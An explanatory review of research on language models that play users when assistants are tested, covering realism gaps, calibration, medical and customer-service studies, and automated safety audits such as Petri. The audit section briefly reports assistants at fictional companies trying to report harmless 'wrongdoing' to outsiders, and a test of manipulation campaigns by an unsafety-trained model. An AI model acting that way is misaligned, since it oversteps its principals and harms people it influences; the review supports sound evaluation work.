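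The other May study, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), introduced a framework called realsim, which compares real and simulated users on eight dimensions, including what they ask for, the feedback they give and what they disclose about themselves. It covers about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from computer hardware to mental health. Simulated users gave much more praise than real users, and they more often expressed joy and mentioned relationships, past events and future plans. In job applications, real users mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, whereas GPT-4o mini, playing the user, often asked how to do it. A test with that simulator would therefore partly measure how well the chatbot gives instructions instead of how well it writes and edits.

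Liu and colleagues ran each general-purpose model twice, once as "a human user" and once with a persona that fitted the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The persona made all three models less realistic in how much they disclosed. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 as a generic user and 2,102 with a persona. Models given a life story tend to recount it. This may be the study's most important result for safety testers, who rely heavily on detailed personas.

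UserLM was closest to real users on most dimensions, although some of the real conversations came from the same source as its training data. It wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation, and the emotions it expressed didn't vary enough with the subject. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when choosing a brand name, but UserLM didn't reproduce this difference.

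Asking a language model which user sounds human is a much quicker check, but it can be misleading. In *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a judge model compared a real conversation with a simulated one and picked the one whose user seemed more human. On two collections of search questions, it picked users simulated by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 more often than it picked the real users. Yet in one of those collections, both models used a less varied vocabulary than people did. Scores also varied with the choice of judge model. When GPT-4o simulated the user, its rated similarity to real users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81.

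In another experiment, Hathidara and colleagues replaced the full description of what a user wanted with a topic of three to eight words. On one collection, this made Claude's messages more natural but less like those of the actual user it was meant to imitate. Its win rate against real users rose from 0.62 to 0.84, while its similarity to that user fell from 0.213 to 0.189.

### Old faults and new ones

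The simulated telephone users of 2005 varied too little, were too patient and made too few odd requests. Users simulated by language models have all three faults in some form, partly for different reasons.

Language-model users vary their words more than the telephone simulators did, but not their manner. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, presents or courses of study with an assistant and 1,856 in which simulated users did the same. Changing a simulated user's biography evidently does little to change how it treats the assistant. The simulated users had 85 profiles that differed in age, job and personality, but they were polite in 99.8% of conversations, against 4.7% for people, and gave purely positive feedback in 99.6%, against 25.1%. People usually gave no feedback.

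*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones who were known to have eventually bought or not. The simulated customers behaved realistically when they stood in for people who bought. Almost all the error came from those standing in for people who didn't, because they kept deliberating when a real person would have written "busy" or stopped replying. A test using mostly buyers would have missed this fault. Simulated users also seem to show less open annoyance. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) found frustration or hostility in 3.2% of human utterances and 0.1% of simulated ones, although the human figure rests on about five of only 154 utterances.

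A simulated user built on a language model can make any request, but researchers usually give it a goal, often one that another language model has summarised from a real conversation. Hathidara and colleagues warn that such summaries may smooth over atypical or incoherent users. If a summary leaves out an odd request, the simulated user is unlikely to make it.

Language-model users also have three faults that are largely new: politeness, giving full information at the start, and role confusion. The telephone simulators produced dialogue acts, which have no tone, so they could not be polite or rude. The better simulators of 2005 matched real callers in how much they said per turn. Simulated callers could not confuse their role because they could only take a caller's actions.

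Recent models still reveal too much at the start. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed much more. A newer version of UserLM came closer to real users. For most fine-tuned simulators, though, between 18.6% and 50.5% of turns contributed nothing to the task, compared with 6.9% for real users.

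The likely common cause is that these models were trained to be assistants. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee et al., 2026) looked for direct evidence of this inside a model. The researchers had the model comment on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They averaged the difference between its internal activations in the two cases to get a direction associated with the user's role. This direction pointed away from traits such as "cooperative" and "accommodating". When the researchers shifted the model's activations in this direction, it wrote shorter, less formal messages with less information.

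They also tested whether the push would make the simulator give up when real users did. After each exchange in 735 recorded conversations, they asked the model whether the user would leave. With the strongest push, it predicted that the user would leave early in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it still identified the right moment in only 4.4%. The experiment supports the explanation that the assistant role suppresses some user behaviour. It also shows that making a simulator more likely to give up doesn't teach it what makes real users lose patience.

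Role confusion may get worse as a conversation goes on. *SPASM* (2026) suggests that a model playing a client picks up the style of the assistant whose messages it reads. The assistant then responds to a client who sounds like an assistant, and both drift further. This is a hypothesis, but it matters for safety tests because they often use long conversations.

### Which faults hide harm

On τ-bench, simulated users mostly made the assistant look better than it was. In safety tests, some of their faults make assistants look safer than they are, but others would make them look more harmful, and a few could do either.

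When simulated users disclose everything at the start, most tests of whether an assistant recognises danger will probably miss harm. The laid-off man in the earlier example mentioned giving away his belongings and left the assistant to work out why. A simulated user with the same biography and a habit of disclosure might mention his job and his suicidal thoughts in the first message. An assistant that handles this well may still miss the hint about the belongings. The same applies to simulated users who answer questions too directly. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played respiratory patients and answered the same clinicians' questions as human actors had. All ten models' answers stayed closer to the question than the actors' did. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts may well sidestep a question about them, and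 a simulator that always answers won't test whether the assistant notices the evasion.

The simulated patients also expressed more negative emotion. An automatic classifier found fear in 2.6% of the actors' responses and, on average, 9.5% of the models' responses. Sadness and disgust were more common too. This extra distress could exaggerate harm in a test of whether an assistant makes anxious users more anxious. It could also make distress easier to notice, so a test of whether the assistant notices it could miss failures. The actors weren't patients, so real patients may differ from both groups.

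Simulated users can also know too much, which is harder to notice. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real users' next messages with simulated ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Its behaviour depended more on whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model, than on whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed the belief.

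| What the assistant did | Real users who pushed back (%) | Simulated users who pushed back (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, and was right | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenged the user, and was wrong | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsed the user's claim, and was right | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsed the user's claim, and was wrong | 12.2 | 58.1 |

The last row is the most worrying for safety tests. Suppose a user falsely believes that a neighbour is sending them coded messages, and the assistant agrees. In Huang's data, most real users accepted such agreement and carried on, while the simulated user objected more than half the time, sometimes correcting the claim it was supposed to believe. In a test of whether an assistant reinforces delusions, a simulator like this would often stop the escalation itself, making the assistant look safer than it is.

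The table suggests the opposite for sycophancy tests, which check whether an assistant abandons a correct answer under pressure. Huang concludes that this simulator applies pressure mainly when the assistant is wrong, so the test measures fact-checking. That slightly overstates the difference, because simulated users resisted correct assistants only a little more than real users did (21.1% versus 19.3%). The simulator's extra objections were mostly to wrong answers, which an assistant should abandon, so a test that counts every retreat as sycophancy would exaggerate the problem.

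Huang ran the analysis by correctness after seeing the main results, and the model that judged correctness belongs to the same family as the simulator. Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did but pushed back far too often, Sonnet after 50% of challenges. The simulators on τ-bench, by contrast, were less confrontational than people, so language-model users don't always agree too much. Testers have to measure how much simulated users agree for the model and kind of conversation they plan to use.

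Simulated users may also expose fewer of an assistant's mistakes. Wang and colleagues found more invented facts in the assistant's replies to people than in its replies to simulated users. They suggest this happened because people asked for specific information the assistant didn't have, such as a weather forecast or a link to a course. If so, tests with vague, contented simulated users would miss this kind of harm. But the comparison wasn't clean, because the simulated users talked only to GPT models, while people also talked to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. People also flagged errors in their own conversations, whereas outside annotators checked the simulated ones.

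In the same study, simulated users promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people. This difference would exaggerate harm in a test that counts a case as harmful when the user agrees to act on dangerous advice, because nearly all such advice would be counted as harmful.

A simulated user's patience can make an assistant look more or less harmful than it would be with real people. A simulated user who stays for 20 exchanges gives the assistant more chances to say something harmful than a person who leaves after three. But a person in crisis who closes the window after a cold reply may come to harm because the conversation ended. A simulator that always writes back gives the assistant a second chance, and the transcript may look like a success.

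None of these comparisons measured the faults among the users who matter most in safety tests. Zhou and colleagues studied role-played customer service. Liu and colleagues included 62 conversations about mental health, but their WildChat data came from a version with toxic conversations removed. Simulated users might resemble people less in dangerous conversations than in ordinary ones, or they might resemble them more. Recordings of real dangerous conversations could settle this, but researchers are less likely to have those than any others.

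## Whether results with simulated users predict results with people

Tests with a simulated user can rank two assistants correctly even when the simulated user behaves quite unlike a person. Suppose assistant A completes 70% of its tasks with people and assistant B completes 60%. A simulator that is too helpful might raise both figures by 12 points, to 82% and 72%. Both figures would be too high, but a developer could still tell from them which assistant is better.

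As before, write J(A, H) and J(A, S) for A's results with people and with simulated users, and let g(A) be the simulator gap J(A, S) − J(A, H). Then

J(A, S) − J(B, S) = [J(A, H) − J(B, H)] + [g(A) − g(B)].

A large gap between results with simulated users and results with people doesn't change the ranking if it is about the same for both assistants. But suppose B asks confusing questions that only a very patient user would answer. The simulator might then add 2 points to A's score and 15 to B's, so that B would lead by 75% to 72% even though A leads by 70% to 60% with people.

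To find out which of these cases applies, someone has to run the same test with simulated users and with people, and compare the results. Measuring how lifelike a simulator is can't show this.

### Simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers at Oxford asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having a medical problem, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios. For each one, they chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

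Participants either talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or were in a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Each group gave 600 answers, about 60 per scenario.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it that it was a patient without medical knowledge and instructed it to describe its symptoms in lay terms and not to invent any. It held ten conversations for each of the 30 pairs of scenario and assistant.

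| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right course of action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant alone, given the full scenario | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patients using an assistant | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People using an assistant | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

For naming conditions, the simulation was closer to the human result than a test of the assistant alone, but it would still have misled a developer. People did worse with an assistant than without one. The control group, which had no assistant, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, and this implies that the control group's success rate was below half. The simulated patients' rate was 60.7%, so a developer who compared it with the control group's would have wrongly concluded that the assistants help.

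Much of the difference probably arose at the end of the conversation, when users chose their final answer. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition to people in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people included one in their final answers only about half as often. They had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. Simulated patients named a relevant condition nearly as often as the assistants mentioned one to people. The simulated patient was told to have no medical knowledge, but GPT-4o still had that knowledge, so it may have recognised the right suggestion.

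The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 pairs, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. People given the same scenario told the assistant different things. Of the 30 human conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A simulated patient that gives the same symptoms every time will get only one of those replies.

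Simulated patients could succeed too often on average and still show which scenarios are dangerous. To test this, the researchers plotted each scenario's success rate with people against its rate with simulated patients, and fitted a straight line for each assistant. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than another, people also did 10 points better on average. For choosing the right course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. Because nearly all the simulated rates were 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means roughly that people did 33 points better on the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those that simulated patients always got wrong.

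That difference is useful but uncertain, because each line is fitted to only ten scenarios. The 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.58, and the other two intervals include zero or just reach it. A shallow slope also doesn't prove that the simulation ranked the scenarios wrongly, because simulated results that jump between 0% and 100% flatten the line even when people find the same scenarios harder.

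For naming medical conditions, a scenario's difficulty for simulated patients did not predict its difficulty for people. The slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, and none of their intervals extended above 0.50.

The study provides little evidence on whether simulation can rank assistants, because people did about equally well with all three. The researchers also used only one simulated patient, with one set of instructions, and added this analysis after registering their plans for the human trial. They ran that trial in autumn 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three assistants. Current assistants may be better at drawing out symptoms, and current simulators may vary more. The researchers say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between the knowledge a model contains and what people get from it.

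### Errors that cancel in the average

Customer service tests allow a finer comparison because each task's difficulty with simulated users is known. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran each retail task from τ-bench five times, with GPT-4o as both the assistant and the customer. They grouped the tasks into six levels by success rate, from 0% to 100%. They then gave three tasks from each level to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o still as the assistant. Each person did four of them.

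They summarised the mismatch as a calibration error, the measure that also forms part of the User-Sim Index. If hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ the share of the human conversations at that level, then

calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|.

Suppose simulated users succeed on 20% of hard tasks and 80% of easy ones, while people succeed on 40% and 60%. If there are equally many hard and easy tasks, both averages are 50%, so comparing them doesn't reveal the difference. The calibration error is 20 points, because the success rates differ by that much on both hard and easy tasks.

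Something close to this happened with speakers of Standard American English. By design, the 18 tasks had an average success rate of 50.0% with simulated users.

| Participants | Success with people (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all | 45.2 | 15.1 |
| Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
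| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average was off by only 0.6 points, but the typical error at a given level of difficulty (the calibration error) was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the calibration error was 20.3 points, and the simulated average was too optimistic by 10.6 points. When the levels have equal weight, the calibration error can't be smaller than the error in the average, so about half of the 20.3 points comes from overall optimism and the rest from errors in which tasks are hard.

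Across all US participants, simulated users' success rates differed most from people's on two groups of tasks. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated conversation had failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time.

Part of the first error would probably have appeared even if the researchers had compared the simulator with itself. A task that simulated users complete 20% of the time in the long run will fail five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Some tasks are therefore in the 0% group by chance, and a second set of five runs would give them a higher rate. For the same reason, the tasks that succeeded in all five runs would have a lower average rate in a second set. Comparing people's results with a fresh set of simulated runs would have removed this problem.

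Small samples also add to the calibration error, because it uses absolute differences, so chance errors don't cancel. Forty people doing four tasks each provide about 27 conversations per level. With so few, even a perfect simulator would show a calibration error of 7 or 8 points, so the differences between the three countries mean little.

The difference between the two American groups has firmer support. The assistant's lower success with speakers of African American Vernacular English remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was largest among people over 55, where the success rate was 33.4% for these speakers and 52.1% for the other group. But all the participants in one group were Black and all those in the other were white, so the study can't show that dialect itself was the cause. Whatever the cause, one simulated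 customer can't represent both groups if the same assistant's success rates with them differ this much.

Changing the simulator affected results about as much as changing the people. On all 115 retail tasks, the same assistant's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could therefore report an improvement of nearly 9 points by changing only the simulator. Newer simulators may also have been trained on the published tasks, and Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of this from that of greater ability.

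Adjusting the simulated customer's instructions lowered the calibration error for some groups and raised it for others. When the researchers told it to use polite words sparingly, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while giving it a Kenyan name and home raised the error for Kenyans by 8.6. Each change also moved tasks between difficulty levels, though some of that movement is chance because each task was run only five times.

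The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to decide who was at fault. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and 24% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40% of the failures with simulated users and 62% of those with people. A developer who worked only from the simulated failures would spend time on the assistant's mistakes in carrying out requests, and would see too few cases where a customer misunderstood something or left out part of the request, which the assistant should also help with.

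Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated users inaccurately measured how well an assistant did and where it failed. They tested only one assistant, so their results don't show whether such tests would have ranked it correctly against another.

### Ranking nine assistants

*SimulatorArena* tests ranking directly, and its results are much more favourable to simulation. In the study, 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or pieces of writing they had chosen themselves, and rated the quality of each interaction from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user on the same problem or topic, and a judge model, also GPT-4o, rated the new conversation.

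The researchers tried several versions of the simulated user. The basic one reasoned about what to write before each message. Others also had a profile of the person they replaced, which GPT-4o wrote from that person's real conversation. For tutoring, the best profile described how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were, how often they asked for clarification and how they responded to corrections. For writing, the best profile also covered the person's writing habits and their preferences for the document.

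The table shows how well the simulated ratings agreed with people's ratings of the interaction. A rank correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings give the same order, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

| Ratings compared across | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Writing, no profile | Writing, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
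| 27 groups of conversations | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| The nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The middle row contains the paper's main result. Each of the 27 groups combines one assistant with one level of difficulty or one type of document. Profiles improved agreement in both tasks. In tutoring, agreement had little room to improve further, because the judge model's ratings of the real human conversations correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.83.

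The bottom row matters more for someone choosing an assistant. The simulated student without a profile wrote 90 words per message, compared with 16 for real users, yet it ranked the nine tutors almost perfectly. Adding the profile made it more lifelike but slightly worse at ranking (0.88 instead of 0.97), though with only nine tutors that difference could easily be chance. This is good evidence that an unrealistic simulator can rank assistants correctly.

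The human ratings are at least partly responsible for the low figures for writing. Seven of the nine assistants had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was hardly any ranking to reproduce. Two people who worked on the same topic with the same assistant often differed by more than that whole range, and in 42% of such pairs their ratings were more than a full point apart. The other two assistants were clearly worse, at 7.45 and 5.92. An ordinary correlation, which reflects the size of such differences, was above 0.9 with or without a profile. Simulated users could evidently tell a bad writing assistant from a good one, but they could not reliably rank the good ones, and neither could people with 51 rated conversations per assistant.

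People also rated the finished documents, and profiles seem to have helped more with these ratings. The rank correlation across the nine assistants rose from 0.57 to 0.90. But people's ratings of the seven better assistants were about as close together as before, so some of that rise may be due to chance.

The simulated student that looked most human predicted people's ratings less well than one that was easier to spot. It had a profile of the person's writing style and a limit on message length, and a judge model trying to tell it from a real student scored only about 5 points from chance. Its correlation with people's ratings over the 27 groups was 0.63. For the simulated student that agreed best with people's ratings, at 0.77, the judge scored about 15 points from chance. Spelling and punctuation probably affect whether a message looks human more than they affect what a tutor does next.

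The profiles also gave the simulator an advantage that it wouldn't have with an unreleased assistant, because each one came from a conversation between the person being simulated and the assistant under test. Someone who kept asking for clarification may have done so because the tutor explained things badly, and the profile would then lead the simulated student to do the same with the same tutor. Part of the gain could therefore come from information about the assistant contained in the profiles. *SimulatorArena* also used a fixed set of profiles to rank 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5, but the human ratings cover only the original nine. A fairer test would use profiles from one assistant's users and human ratings from another's.

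### A check with 1,101 people

Researchers sometimes call a test with simulated users validated when they have confirmed only part of it. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured how often assistants behave as if they were human. It covered 14 behaviours, including claims to have emotions or a childhood, expressions of empathy, and the use of "I". Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants, and three judge models marked the behaviours in each reply.

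The researchers then recruited 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One had instructions to show many of the 14 behaviours and the other to show few. Afterwards, people rated how human-like the chatbot seemed, giving the first version an average of 4.00 out of 5 and the second 3.25. Their written descriptions of the first version also used language more typical of describing a person.

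The experiment confirms that the behaviours, as a group, affect how human an assistant seems to people. This is useful to know because a test could easily count things that users never notice. The experiment also confirms one ranking by the automated test, which gave the first version much higher counts than the second. But the researchers had made the two versions as different as they could. They instructed the first to say that it was sentient and had a body, and the second to avoid even the word "I", so a test with almost any simulated user would have shown a difference between them.

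The experiment doesn't show that simulated users bring out these behaviours as often as people do. To test that, people would have to talk to the ordinary assistants, and the same judges would have to count the behaviours in the assistants' replies. The simulated conversations began with messages written to draw the behaviours out, such as a question about what the assistant most enjoyed doing as a child, which real users may seldom ask. The study's finding that many of the behaviours first appear after the opening exchange also depends on how the simulated user continues the conversation.

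Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether their results depended on which simulator they used. They replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro with two other models, and in a separate test gave the simulated user a needy or an argumentative personality. The frequencies changed, but the ranking of the four broad categories of behaviour stayed the same, with relationship-building the most common. The ranking is therefore more credible than the percentages, although the three simulators may share a fault.

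### Paid participants and real callers

All of these studies use recruited participants as the standard for simulated users. But the participants in the medical study weren't ill, and the people playing customers in both τ-bench studies had bought nothing. The participants in *SimulatorArena* came closer to ordinary use because they chose their own tasks, but they were also paid. If recruited participants differ from real users, a simulator that matches the participants could still mislead developers about real users.

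Researchers on spoken dialogue measured this difference directly using Let's Go, a telephone service that gives bus times in Pittsburgh. The transport authority redirected its customers' calls to the system in the evenings and at weekends, so the callers were people who wanted a bus. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compares 200 of these calls with 102 from students who came to a laboratory and looked up assigned trips.

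The students completed 80.7% of their calls and the real callers 67%. The students took more turns, said more in each one and spoke faster. Real callers interrupted more, asked for help more and more often pressed keys instead of speaking. In a fifth of the real calls, the first input from the caller was only background noise, compared with 2% of the students' calls. Many real callers opened with a route number because they already knew which bus they wanted, while the students gave the place names from their assignments.

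The two groups differed less in the sequence of their conversations. Both supplied information such as destinations in about the same proportion of their actions, although the students gave more yes-or-no answers. Ai and colleagues conclude that recordings of students may be good enough to build a simulator that produces dialogue acts, but not one for studying interruptions or other features of speech. They counted a call as complete once the system had looked up a bus and reported the result, even if it had misunderstood the caller.

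A later competition on the same bus service tested whether results with recruited callers at least rank systems correctly. Black, Burger and colleagues (*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*) first had callers, mostly dialogue researchers, try the systems with assigned trips. Three of the systems then answered calls from the public.

| System | Correct result with test callers (%) | Correct result with the public (%) |
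|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9 | 60.3 |
| System 3 | 89.4 | 64.6 |
| System 4 | 74.6 | 71.9 |

System 3 led System 4 by 15 points with the test callers but trailed it by 7 with the public. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. In terms of the earlier equation, moving from the public to test callers added 24.8 points to System 3 and 2.7 to System 4. That difference of 22 points was enough to reverse System 4's lead with the public.

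Speech recognition seems to have been the main reason. System 3's word error rate rose from 28% with the test callers to 43% with the public, and System 4's from 28% to 36%. System 4 always asked for one piece of information at a time, which Black and colleagues think led the public to give answers it could recognise. Researchers who build dialogue systems know how to talk to one without that guidance. An assistant that only works well for people who know how to phrase a request could likewise do better with expert testers, or with a language model playing the user, than with the public.

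Real users did worse than recruited ones in both bus studies, which suggests that studies comparing language-model users with recruited participants understate how optimistic simulation is. That may not hold for medical advice. A real patient doesn't have to remember symptoms from a written description, and can answer a follow-up question by noticing where it hurts. They also have more reason to keep going until the advice makes sense, though they may be too frightened to follow it. The medical researchers acknowledge that their scenarios left out urgency and stress. Testing with recruited participants is still better than testing with no people, but for a service already in use, a sample of real conversations would be a better check.

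### Which results carried over

Results with simulated users best predicted results with people when whole assistants differed greatly. Simulated students ranked the nine tutors much as people did, simulated writers separated two weak assistants from seven good ones, and the human-likeness test correctly ordered two versions that the researchers had made very different. This is because, by the equation, an assistant that is far worse than another will usually still score lower unless the simulator favours it by an unusually large amount. In the restaurant-booking experiment, scores averaged over six simulated users also predicted people's ratings well.

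Simulated users are less reliable for measuring small differences between assistants. The spread of nearly 9 points between simulated customers on τ-bench is larger than many improvements a developer might want to detect. Testing two assistants with the same simulator removes the error they share, but the remaining error can still exceed a real difference of two or three points. An improvement is particularly doubtful if the developer found it by tuning against that simulator.

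Success rates with simulated users were a poor guide to success rates with people, even where an average happened to be right. The pattern of success across situations also carried over poorly. The medical study found at best a weak relationship between how hard scenarios were for simulated patients and how hard they were for people, and Seshadri and colleagues found that people succeeded on nearly a third of the tasks that every simulated customer had failed. Both kinds of error matter more to someone looking for an assistant's weak points than to someone choosing between assistants, because averaging over many conversations doesn't show which ones go wrong. Results for one group of users didn't carry over reliably to another, and the reasons for failure also differed.

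These conclusions come from few assistants, and mostly from models that are no longer current. A developer can check them cheaply for a new product by having simulated users and people attempt the same tasks, perhaps 20, with several assistants that clearly differ in quality. If the simulator ranks those assistants incorrectly, its results provide very little evidence about which of two similar assistants is better. Even if it ranks them correctly, the developer still needs to compare its success rates and its list of hard cases with results from people.

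## How safety tests use simulated users, and how assistants recognise them

Safety tests depend more on simulated users than customer-service tests do, because developers can't easily repeat a test with real people when the user is supposed to be suicidal, manic or planning a crime. In many safety tests, the model that plays the user also generates the rest of the assistant's environment, including the emails the assistant reads and the output of the programs it runs.

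### The parts of an automated audit

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, runs tests of this kind, which are called automated audits. It uses three language models: the assistant under test, a judge, and an auditor that plays the user and the surroundings. AI companies use such tools before they release a model and publish the results in its system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and behaviour.

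An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of the situation the auditor should create and the behaviour it should look for. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the tool, includes more than 170, one of which concerns flattery of a user in a manic episode. A tester could write a similar one in two sentences: "Play a man who hasn't slept for four days and wants to put his savings into a business idea. See whether the assistant encourages him." The auditor then makes up the man's job and plan, writes the assistant's standing instructions and sends the first message.

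The conversation then runs for up to 30 turns by default. The auditor reads each reply before it writes the next message, so it can change its approach. It can also give the assistant invented tools. If the assistant calls one to look up the man's bank balance, the auditor makes up a balance. In τ-bench the assistant worked with an actual database, but here the auditor has to keep everything it makes up consistent.

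When the assistant responds well, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different message. One audit can therefore contain several branches of the same conversation, and testers have to decide how to score them. Suppose the assistant does something harmful in only the first of three branches. The audit's failure score is 1 if a failure in any branch counts, 0.33 if the testers average the branches, and 0 if they use only the last one.

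Finally, the judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy. It gives reasons that cite particular messages.

This setup is good for finding problems, because the auditor can keep trying until something goes wrong. Anthropic considers single cases of concerning behaviour informative whatever the average scores are. But an invented world can produce misbehaviour that a real one might not. In Petri's first trial, assistants working for fictional companies sometimes tried to report supposed wrongdoing to outsiders even when it was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following a familiar kind of story.

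### Why the scores compare assistants but don't estimate rates

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another. Their absolute values depend on how many seed instructions could plausibly bring out the behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary.

Petri's own library, which grew from 111 seeds to 181 with this release, illustrates the problem. Suppose that 20 of the original seeds could lead an assistant to encourage a delusion, and that none of the 70 new seeds concerns delusions. If assistant A encourages the delusion in 10 of those 20 seeds and assistant B in 5, A's rate across the whole library falls from 9.0% to 5.5% and B's from 4.5% to 2.8%, although neither assistant has changed and A still encourages delusions twice as often as B.

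In general, if a share wₖ of the seeds creates situations of kind k, and the assistant's harm rate in those situations is rₖ, the audit's overall harm rate is

R = Σ wₖ rₖ.

To calculate the harm rate in real use, a tester would have to replace each wₖ with the share of real conversations of that kind and each rₖ with the rate among real users in that situation, but can't get either number from an audit.

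Even the ranking of assistants depends on the mix of seeds if the score combines different kinds of harm. Suppose assistant A fails 10% of the time on delusions and 40% on fraud, while assistant B fails 30% and 15% of the time. If 80% of the seeds concern delusions and the rest concern fraud, A's overall failure rate is 16% and B's is 27%. If the proportions are reversed, A's rate is 34% and B's is 18%. A comparison on one narrow behaviour is therefore more reliable than a comparison of overall scores.

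Developers use audits mainly to compare models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, Anthropic described the model as slightly worse than one of its Opus models on overall misaligned behaviour. The same card reports a test of whether a version of Mythos without safety training could run a campaign to influence people. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the model had influenced simulated people instead of real ones.

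### Hidden aims in six turns

An auditor that adapts to each assistant gives each one a different test. To limit these differences, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (October 2026) planned part of every conversation in advance in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Their benchmark covers 809 behaviours, from supporting a student's own reasoning to avoiding claims of love for the user. A language model wrote three scenarios for each behaviour, each with a teenage and an adult version.

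The simulated user has an open goal and a hidden adversarial one. In one example, a learner asks the assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course. The hidden goal is to get the assistant to decide instead of helping the learner think it through. The scenario also sets objectives for particular turns, such as mentioning at the third turn that enrolment is about to close, but the simulated user generates the wording. Conversations last at most six turns.

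The planned objectives made repeated tests more alike. Two runs of the same scenario differed 6.1% of the time in which objectives they covered, compared with 18.9% without the plan. Telling the simulated user to seek a failure may have mattered less. The share of failures found rose from 35.9% to 39.8% with that instruction, with a 95% interval of −3.7 to 12.0 percentage points for the difference.

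To choose the simulator, five experts rated the realism of six language models in ten scenarios each, without knowing which model was which. Claude Sonnet 5 came first, at 0.42 standard deviations above the average, and Grok 4.3 came second, at 0.04. Sixty conversations is a small sample for a choice that affects all 48,540 conversations in the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 was also one of the ten assistants under test, so it played both the user and the assistant in a tenth of the conversations. As in *SimulatorArena*, the simulator that seems most human may not best predict results with people.

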